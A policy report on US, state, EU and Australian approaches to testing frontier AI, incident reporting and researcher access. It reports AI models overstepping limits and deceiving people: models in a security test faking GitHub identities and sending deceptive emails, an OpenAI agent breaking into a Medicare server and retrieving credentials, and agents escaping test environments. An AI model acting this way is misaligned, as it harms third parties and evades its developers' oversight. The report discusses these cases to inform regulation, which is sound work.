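The AI Security Institute has been more open. In July 2026 it tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it later disclosed that the models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The models invented identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, tried to manipulate people who maintain software there, and sent deceptive emails. GitHub confirmed that this broke its terms of service.

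The institute explained that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, so the count does not show that Mythos 5 is eight times as dangerous as its rival. The conditions also differed from ordinary use, because the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important classifiers, the filters that normally catch attempts at hacking.

Even so, the result is useful because it shows that two leading models left the intended test environment and targeted strangers, for reasons the researchers did not fully understand. The disclosure was awkward for the institute, whose precautions had failed to stop the models. The institute is now building stricter network controls and live monitoring. Because it disclosed the incident publicly rather than in a private note to the two developers, other testers can learn from the mistake.

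### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which added a second way for the government to access the companies' models. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), expressly rules out interpreting the access scheme as authority for mandatory licensing.

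The scheme works as follows:

1. Government agencies develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the protection of government secrets, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on meets that standard.
3. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it.
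4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They are meant to include companies that run critical infrastructure, which could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

Under the order, the period ends when the trusted partners get the model, and the public may have to wait longer. News reports usually describe the period as 30 days before release.

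The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. This could be as useful as the reviews, since a warning about a flaw helps only if it reaches somebody who can fix it. But the order provided no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service.

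The officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline. At first the White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August the White House went over the text with selected companies, and three people familiar with the discussions told reporters that it did not plan to publish the framework (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

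Some of the contents leaked the same day. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model is one that is closed (its developer does not publish the weights), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The order's own test covers only hacking, but the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions, so it is unclear whether a model that was unusually good at biology but ordinary at hacking would be covered.

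During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. The developer's employees would have limited access. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single agency in charge.

Excluding open models is hard to reconcile with the scheme's purpose. As Nolan notes, the models that worry the US government most include open releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary American review was always unlikely to cover those before release. But for American models, a check before release would be more valuable for an open model than a closed one, because the developer can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it but can still change a closed one.

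Timing is another difficulty. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. Testers then examine nearly the finished product, but the developer has little time to fix the problems they find. A review just before launch also doesn't cover the months in which a company uses the model internally. OpenAI's researchers traced the Hugging Face breach back to early May, when agents in a test involving an unreleased model began leaving one another notes, so a launch review might have come too late.

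### The argument over secrecy

The White House declined to comment on why it withheld the framework, but there is a reasonable case for confidentiality. A published test of hacking ability would give attackers a list of what the NSA considers dangerous. It would also let a developer train a model to do well on the test, or to stay just below the threshold. Findings about unrepaired flaws need the same protection as the jailbreaks that rival developers share. Companies will be reluctant to hand over their most valuable unreleased product if a rival might read about it, so the order provides for nondisclosure terms and intellectual property protection.

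Critics mostly accept that some of this should stay secret. Londoño (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees that the government should not release details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, but he sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. His post, which Homeland Security Newswire carries as *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, argues that outside evaluations are meant to let people trust a model without taking the developer's word for it. If the evaluation is secret, people have to take the government's word as well. They may suspect favouritism if a model passes and a grudge if it fails.

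Smaller developers have a more practical complaint. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* observed that a company that was not briefed has to decide whether to join a scheme whose terms it has not read. If customers come to prefer models that the government has reviewed, the companies briefed on 4 August will have an advantage over the others. In September 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argued that Congress also needs the full text while it is writing its own rules.

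The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, also sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But at the end of October, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The critics' argument is stronger. There are good reasons to keep the test questions, detailed results and companies' technical information secret, but those reasons don't apply to the definition of a covered model, the list of participating companies or the rules for choosing trusted partners, because an attacker would learn almost nothing from them.

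The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a compromise for material that has to stay secret. The NSA's director currently helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, and nobody outside is in a position to catch a mistake. The Federation would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and staff with security clearances, and they take no money from the developers they would assess. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. This would lengthen a short review, and the public still wouldn't see the results, but independent experts would have checked them.

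### Few staff and a confused chain of command

CAISI, which the Associated Press calls "tiny", has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. The centre has also lost other staff.

Testing is getting harder because many models now work as agents, which take dozens of steps on their own. Testers once needed to check only a model's final answer, but Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that a serious mistake along the way may not show in that answer. For example, an agent may book the right flight but do something alarming in the process. Testers therefore have to review the record of each step, and 30 days may not be enough for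 a capable model. The Congressional Research Service also lists a review too short to identify the risks as one way the scheme could fail.

It is also unclear who is in charge. In May, NIST called CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. In June, Trump gave the decision about covered models to the NSA. In August, OpenAI asked the administration to put the Commerce Department's specialists at the centre of any cybersecurity testing, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026). In October, the administration was instead planning to transfer three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)). By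 November, CAISI's officials were informally reporting to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

Some people think the move could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. Others fear that political appointees will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. There is no evidence so far that this has happened, but CAISI no longer publishes its research, so outsiders would have difficulty detecting it.

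Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, raises a different objection: treating model safety as a matter of national security pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights into the background. He has a point, because NIST's account of the agreements focuses on national security and the order's tests focus on hacking. A model that was exceptionally good at defrauding pensioners might go through both processes without anyone flagging that risk.

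### How free companies are to refuse

The arrangements described so far are formally voluntary. A developer can decline to sign an agreement, keep a model out of the review or withdraw. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers do any of these things.

The companies have reasons to cooperate, however, and some have little to do with safety. Any developer deciding whether to volunteer will have noticed how the administration treated Anthropic. Before July 2026 the administration had required the company to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, and Londoño describes the use of export controls against its Fable and Mythos models. The administration had also put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

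Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The left-leaning Center for American Progress wants clear limits on any attempt to restrict a model, including mandatory disclosures and access to the courts.

These groups rarely agree, and they are probably right on this point. A real licensing law would specify what a company must submit, what standard it must meet and how it could appeal. Under the present arrangement, companies can refuse without breaking any rule, but those that cooperate have no published standard to cite if officials object to their models. The order also includes the usual clause stating that it creates no rights enforceable in court. Much therefore depends on a developer's relationship with the current administration.

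### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026, after a series of security incidents that summer, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

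Trump published the document on Truth Social, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company promised "four layers of controls and audits", and deadlines were set at a White House meeting on 3 December. The table combines the promises with the deadlines from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

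| Layer | What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including on cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep them from entering systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Team formed by 31 December 2026 |
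| External auditor | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the work and receive the reports | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The companies face no penalty for failing to meet these commitments. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time, and Zuckerberg described them as a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

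The December deadlines are better than a promise with no dates, but they are undemanding. A company meets the most important one by hiring an auditor, and no date has been set for the auditor to finish. According to CNA's report of the White House statement, the companies agreed to announce a process for their internal controls by the end of the year, with only "minimum" standards required a month later. The signatories also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and stressed the need for auditing standards, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*, a Brazilian report on the meeting. Auditors may therefore start work before those standards are agreed.

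More fundamentally, the commitment does not give the government access to anything. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls work, not what the model can do. In principle, an auditor could read the procedures, inspect the logs and interview staff without prompting the model. The reports go to a committee of the company's board. The company hires the auditor and can limit its access or dispense with it, as the Associated Press notes of outside evaluators generally. The administration had not explained by early November how it would check that the companies were keeping the commitment.

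The commitment may well improve how the six companies run themselves, because independent directors can challenge executives and a board will find it difficult to ignore an auditor's written report. But it adds very little to the CAISI agreements as a way of telling the government about dangerous models. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights nonprofit, has asked what role remains for government testers if companies are encouraged to hire their own.

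### What three bills would change

Three bills in Congress would replace much of this with legal duties. Representative Lori Trahan has revised her FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have circulated a draft of the SAFE AI Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ on who outside the company must be given access to a model, and on what happens if that person has serious concerns about it.

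| | Who outside the company sees the model | With what power |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Government testers, if the company has signed | None over release; repairs are voluntary |
| June 2026 framework | Officials from several agencies, if the company submits the model | The order creates no licensing power |
| Joint Commitment | Possibly nobody; an auditor must check the controls | None; the auditor's findings go to the company's board |
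| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Government could block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The developer needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the company | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block release |

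Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, and it is clearly the strongest on access. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally as well as before release, which would close the gap that the Hugging Face breach exposed. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

It also requires the most from the government. CAISI struggles to keep a director, and placing capable evaluators inside every leading developer would take many more people and much more than $10 million a year. FRONTIER and MONITOR avoid this problem by relying on outside organisations, which could provide enough testers sooner. But these organisations would need protection from pressure by the companies they inspect, which would also be their customers. Their work would have firmer consequences under MONITOR,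 because a developer could not release its model without approval. FRONTIER has no binding standards, so the government might find it harder to justify blocking a model.

None of the bills was law in early December 2026. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety, and only the SAFE AI Act had sponsors from both parties. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which may improve the bills' chances there. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

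## How incidents are reported to authorities

Incident reporting begins after something has gone wrong, unlike pre-release testing, which gives a government an idea of what a model might do. California and the European Union already require frontier developers to report incidents, and New York's requirement takes effect on 1 January 2027.

An incident-reporting rule has to settle five things. The trigger is the event a company must report, which may be actual harm, such as a death, or a dangerous act that hurt nobody. The deadline is the time allowed for reporting, and it matters a good deal whether that time runs from the incident or from when the company discovers it. The recipient is the authority that gets the report, which may or may not be able to act on the problem. Confidentiality rules determine who else can read the report, and publication rules determine what the public learns,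 which may be only a yearly total.

### The rules in California, New York and the EU

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or injury;
2. a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm;
3. loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
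4. a model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a CBRN weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An incident can qualify for reporting before anyone is harmed only if a model deceives its developer.

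A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. The developer can amend it later. Members of the public can also file reports through an online portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can bring the case.

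New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act matches California's law on some key definitions but differs markedly elsewhere, including on the reporting deadline. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, a deadline the law firm Fisher Phillips describes as one of the most contentious points in the negotiations. Reports go to the Department of Financial Services. A new office there will administer the act and can approve federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk. California's law has a similar provision, so complying with a federal rule could one day satisfy both states' reporting requirements.

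The EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. The act sets no number of days for this. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, fills the gap with these deadlines for a first report:

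- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and submits a final report within 60 days after that. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, but the act's reporting duty still applies to it.

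| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm | Critical safety incidents; some key definitions match California's | Serious harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment; the Code also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches |
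| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay" under the act; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests; the state may pass reports to the Legislature, governor, federal government and state agencies | The new office's rules may add detail | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
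| Later publication | Anonymised annual summary, from 2027 | Annual report by the new office | No duty to publish incident reports |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Duty in force since August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers since August 2026 |

A short deadline can be weak if it starts only when a company has concluded that an incident occurred, because a company that is slow to reach that conclusion has longer to report. The EU's Code partly avoids this by letting reasonable suspicion start the deadline. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so an incident that nobody at the company notices can go unreported indefinitely without breaching it.

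### The OpenAI agent in Australia

Australia had no comparable reporting duty in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The model was supposed to use published statistics.

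Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, but failed. Between about four and five in the morning on 19 June (18 June in the United States), it turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme. It found it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read internal files and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached any patient's records.

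Neither OpenAI nor the government noticed the Medicare intrusion at the time. After the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI reviewed its earlier training and test runs and found the intrusion on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* (2026). The tabled documents show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, Australian time.

OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 30 days after the discovery and 84 days after the breach. It emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for the public to report security flaws. The agency checks the inbox once a day, and its staff started work on the message on the afternoon of 11 September. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw and notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. The prime minister's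 office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after OpenAI's email.

The public learned of the breach on 24 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that he was deeply disappointed by the company's delay and said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the intrusion. OpenAI's month of silence after the discovery is the hardest part to excuse, but the government then took two weeks to tell the public. The tabled messages show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

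The September email also seems to have contained a mistake. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, the passwords and keys that open other parts of a system. Eighteen days later it published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to IT-Online's account of the apology, what the model had retrieved included credentials.

The apology also covered incidents of varying seriousness at three other public bodies. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics and settings, whereas the material from the Institute of Health and Welfare appears to have been public already. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*, OpenAI later added a fifth case, in which a model researching wildfires used crafted queries to work out hidden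 details of a New South Wales fire-history database.

Hugging Face caught the intruder itself in July, but the Australian agencies had not noticed their break-in and depended entirely on OpenAI to tell them. The three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed either. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* adds that Google's Gemini got into several systems by guessing login details. Victims cannot report a break-in they have not noticed, which is a strong reason to require the developer to report it.

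### What the three regimes would have required

California's law would probably not have required OpenAI to report the incident. The agent did not touch any model's weights, nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI had arguably lost control of the model, but that counts only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to escape monitoring. The agent got around a website's restrictions, but there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI in this way. If the incident had qualified, OpenAI would have had 15 days from 11 August to report it. That deadline, 26 August, was about two weeks before OpenAI's email.

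New York's law was not yet in force. If it had been, the incident probably would not have qualified there either, assuming the state applies a definition close to California's. If it had qualified and OpenAI had reached its conclusion on the day of discovery, the report would have been due on 14 August.

The strongest case that OpenAI had a duty to report the incident is under EU rules. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention hacking, and none of the harms it lists clearly occurred. But the Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which expressly include cyberattacks, and an unauthorised intruder running commands on a government server could reasonably count as one. If so, OpenAI, as a signatory to the Code, should have reported it by 16 August. However, the Act's duties fall on companies that put general-purpose models on the European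 market, and this model was an internal prototype. The affected server was also in Australia, and it is uncertain whether the AI Office would expect a report about harm outside the EU.

None of these reports would have gone to Australia. Companies must report to officials in California, New York and Brussels, but need not notify the organisation whose system a model has entered. California's law allows the state to pass reports to its own Legislature, governor and agencies and to the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments. OpenAI could therefore have met every one of these deadlines while Services Australia kept running a server with an unfixed flaw.

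### Australia's review and its plan for a duty

Albanese's government commissioned a rapid review from several agencies and released its 18 recommendations on 10 November 2026. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, and accepted all the recommendations. They include:

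- considering mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by AI agents;
- exploring legal protections for those who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities;
- considering changes to the criminal law for serious misconduct.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes a possible offence of "failure to prevent" harm, which would apply to a company if its model did something harmful that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. The government has not released the full review, and Albanese suggested national security was the reason. Australia's federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

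On the same day, the government announced that it would legislate. Frontier developers operating in Australia would have to notify the government of incidents "rapidly", maintain security controls, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks and allow independent evaluation of their models. They would also have to keep up with revised standards. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties". The bill is due in parliament in 2027, and the government has not yet defined an incident, a frontier company or "rapidly".

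According to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament in October that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that notification was then at their discretion. Their support is useful, but it commits them to little until the government decides what counts as a breach and how soon it must be reported.

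### How soon to report, and how much

In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum argues for narrow rules and realistic deadlines. It fears a flood of trivial reports, and warns that vague definitions lead companies to interpret the same rule differently, so that nobody can compare their figures. The Australian review's phrase "misaligned behaviour" could easily cause this problem, because it covers both a model that skips a tedious step and pretends to have done it and one that breaks into a server. The Forum wants reporting to be triggered by concrete thresholds or types of harm, with advice from the companies that will have to report.

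The FMF also argues that some deadlines implicitly require a company to have already found the root cause and measured the damage, which leads companies to submit unreliable reports or face an unrealistic burden. OpenAI's apparent mistake about credentials shows that reports can be unreliable, but OpenAI made that mistake after a month's delay, so more time doesn't guarantee accuracy. A first notice also doesn't need to explain the cause. California asks for a short statement and accepts amendments, and the EU's Code spreads the detail over several reports. These provisions address most of the FMF's objection to short deadlines.

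The Australian case shows the benefit of early notice. Services Australia confirmed the flaw five days after OpenAI's email. If OpenAI had written on 12 August, the agency could have fixed the flaw about four weeks sooner. During those weeks, anyone else who found the same route could have used it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Kwon said that the company would now notify affected parties immediately and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

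The FMF is more convincing when it warns that requiring companies to report incidents does not make governments able to respond. A three-day deadline would achieve little if the report arrived in the same public inbox as OpenAI's email. Governments that want fast notice need an address that someone monitors at night and at weekends, and they need to tell developers what that address is.

Reporting rules are harder to write for near misses, which the FMF would leave to voluntary channels. The Australian intrusion shows how much a narrow definition can leave out. It falls below California's threshold, although few people would call it trivial. Albanese said that its direct implications were minor but that similar behaviour elsewhere might be more serious. An agent that treats a refusal as an obstacle may copy some statistics from one server and disrupt a hospital through another. Serious accidents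 are rare, so a regulator that waits for them will have few cases to learn from, and each will have done serious harm.

A House of Commons committee listed the absence of mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses among ten critical weaknesses in Britain's safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, predicts that unauthorised access by AI models will become more frequent and more consequential. It says California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and that how to sort this information is one of the main choices facing the state.

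OpenAI's review, however, covered billions of training and test runs, and having to report every odd one would make the few that mattered hard to find. A better rule would require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's system, whatever the damage. Engineers can usually establish this from their logs without estimating deaths or financial losses. The rule would cover the Medicare portal incident and the three break-ins that Anthropic found. Companies could report failed attempts in a periodic summary, much as they already send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

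### How a duty to report can discourage sharing

A developer may discover that its agents have escaped a test environment before it knows whether they reached anyone else's system. Its engineers may want to warn rival companies through the FMF's confidential channel, but the warning would also be a dated record of what the company knew. If the incident later turned out to be reportable, a regulator could count the 15-day or 72-hour reporting deadline from when the warning was sent, and a prosecutor could quote it in court.

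The companies that receive the warning have a similar problem, because searching their own logs may reveal incidents that they then have to report. Some lawyers would advise the engineers to wait until they were certain, or to put nothing in writing. That advice would delay or prevent the warning and leave investigators with fewer records. The FMF therefore wants lawmakers to ensure that taking part in an exchange does not in itself trigger a duty to report.

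This is reasonable if it means that the duty depends on what the model did, not on whether the company discussed it. But it would be a mistake to exempt an incident because the company had already shared it with its rivals, since a company could then tell five competitors about a break-in without telling the victim.

Limiting how authorities can use reported information addresses the fear of punishment more directly. Australia already has "limited use" protections for some disclosures of cyber incidents, which restrict when authorities can use what a company tells them in enforcement action against it. The review recommended exploring similar protections for AI incidents. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises the final report of a parliamentary committee that went further. The committee proposed stopping regulators from basing penalties on information that companies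 must give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they found.

Such protection is narrower than immunity, because the company can still face penalties for the incident itself. In a comparable arrangement in American aviation, pilots send confidential reports to NASA, which removes identifying details. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The deadline rewards prompt reporting rather than confessions made after an investigation has begun.

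An AI version would need similar conditions. Without them, a company could hand over its most damaging documents in the hope of preventing the regulator from using them, and investigators would have to prove they had learned the same facts another way. Protection should therefore lapse if a company reports late or leaves out something it knows. Australia's announcement of 10 November did not mention limited-use protection, although the government has accepted the recommendation to explore it. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but SB 53 does not stop the attorney general from using a company's report in a case against that company.

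## How academics and independent researchers get access and report flaws

People outside AI companies often find flaws that staff have missed. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) lists many examples from models already on the market. Some researchers got past safeguards by writing in languages with little training data. Others showed that customers could remove a model's safeguards by training it further through the company's own interface. The flaws that outside researchers can find depend on how much of the system the developer lets them examine.

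### Levels of access

| What the researcher can use | What it adds |
|---|---|
| The public product, such as a chatbot | How the finished system answers an ordinary user |
| A programming interface (API), through which the researcher's own software sends prompts | How often a flaw appears over thousands of prompts |
| A model with fewer safeguards, because its developer has not trained it to refuse or has turned off its filters | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards |
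| Some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and the chance to train it further | How close it came to a different answer, and whether a little training undoes its safeguards |
| Internal records, such as source code, training data and the company's own test results | Whether the company's account of its tests is accurate, and where a behaviour may have come from |
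| The weights | How the whole model produces an answer, studied on a fixed copy that the company cannot change or withdraw |

When a chatbot declines to explain how to grow a pathogen, someone using the public product can't tell whether a filter caught the question, the model refused or the website cut off the answer. Testing a version without safeguards would show whether the model can explain it. Finding a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, may require access to the model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that methods relying only on prompts and answers have proved unreliable for finding backdoors.

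Researchers call access to inputs and outputs "black-box", access to some internals "grey-box" and full access to the model "white-box". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls access to a company's internal records "outside-the-box". Auditors can read these records, such as test results, without access to the model, and even a researcher who has the weights may know nothing about how the company tested them. The terms aren't used consistently. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, grey-box access means access to the logs, instructions and records of agents' actions held by a business that uses another company's model. A promise of "grey-box access" is therefore unclear unless the developer specifies what it will provide.

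Most outsiders get black-box access at best. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that deeper access is rare and at the developer's discretion. Exceptions include the access given to government testers in the US and Britain, and pilots with the non-profits METR and Apollo Research. Companies have reason to be careful, because each outsider with access to an unreleased model adds to the risk of a leak, and supporting outsiders takes staff time. Researchers can avoid asking permission by downloading an open model such as Meta's Llama, but they may not be studying the system that most people use.

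### What the researcher programmes offer

OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes for outside researchers. The table is based on OpenAI's application page and *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, and Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (March 2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Researchers at a university or other research organisation, and nonprofits that do research | Researchers working on AI safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority |
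| Grant | Up to $1,000 of API credit, valid for 12 months | $1,000 of API credit, and more in rare cases |
| Models | Publicly available ones | Standard ones, with no unreleased models |
| Decisions | Every three months | Every month, with no reply to unsuccessful applicants |
| Exemption from the usage policy | None, though researchers can appeal if they lose access | None, though close collaborators of Anthropic staff can seek one separately |
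| Company review of publications | No stated right to review or delay | Not mentioned |

These programmes give researchers a discount on a product that anyone in a supported country can buy. That helps a doctoral student with no budget, but it doesn't give the student deeper access to the model than other customers have. Anthropic sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week, which explains why it doesn't reply to unsuccessful applicants, but not why they have no way to learn the reason. OpenAI also offers academics free use of ChatGPT, as R&D World reports, but that programme helps scientists use AI in their own work and is separate from the credits for studying models.

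In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes research about its models and asks researchers to report safety or security problems immediately. It says it may want to take "appropriate actions to protect our users" when a publication concerns security or misuse, but doesn't specify them. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), written for safety researchers testing models before release, had no clause on publication, but let the company read their prompts and end their access without notice. Researchers on these terms don't need permission to publish, but they have no written guarantee that they will keep their access if a paper embarrasses OpenAI.

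### From discovery to repair

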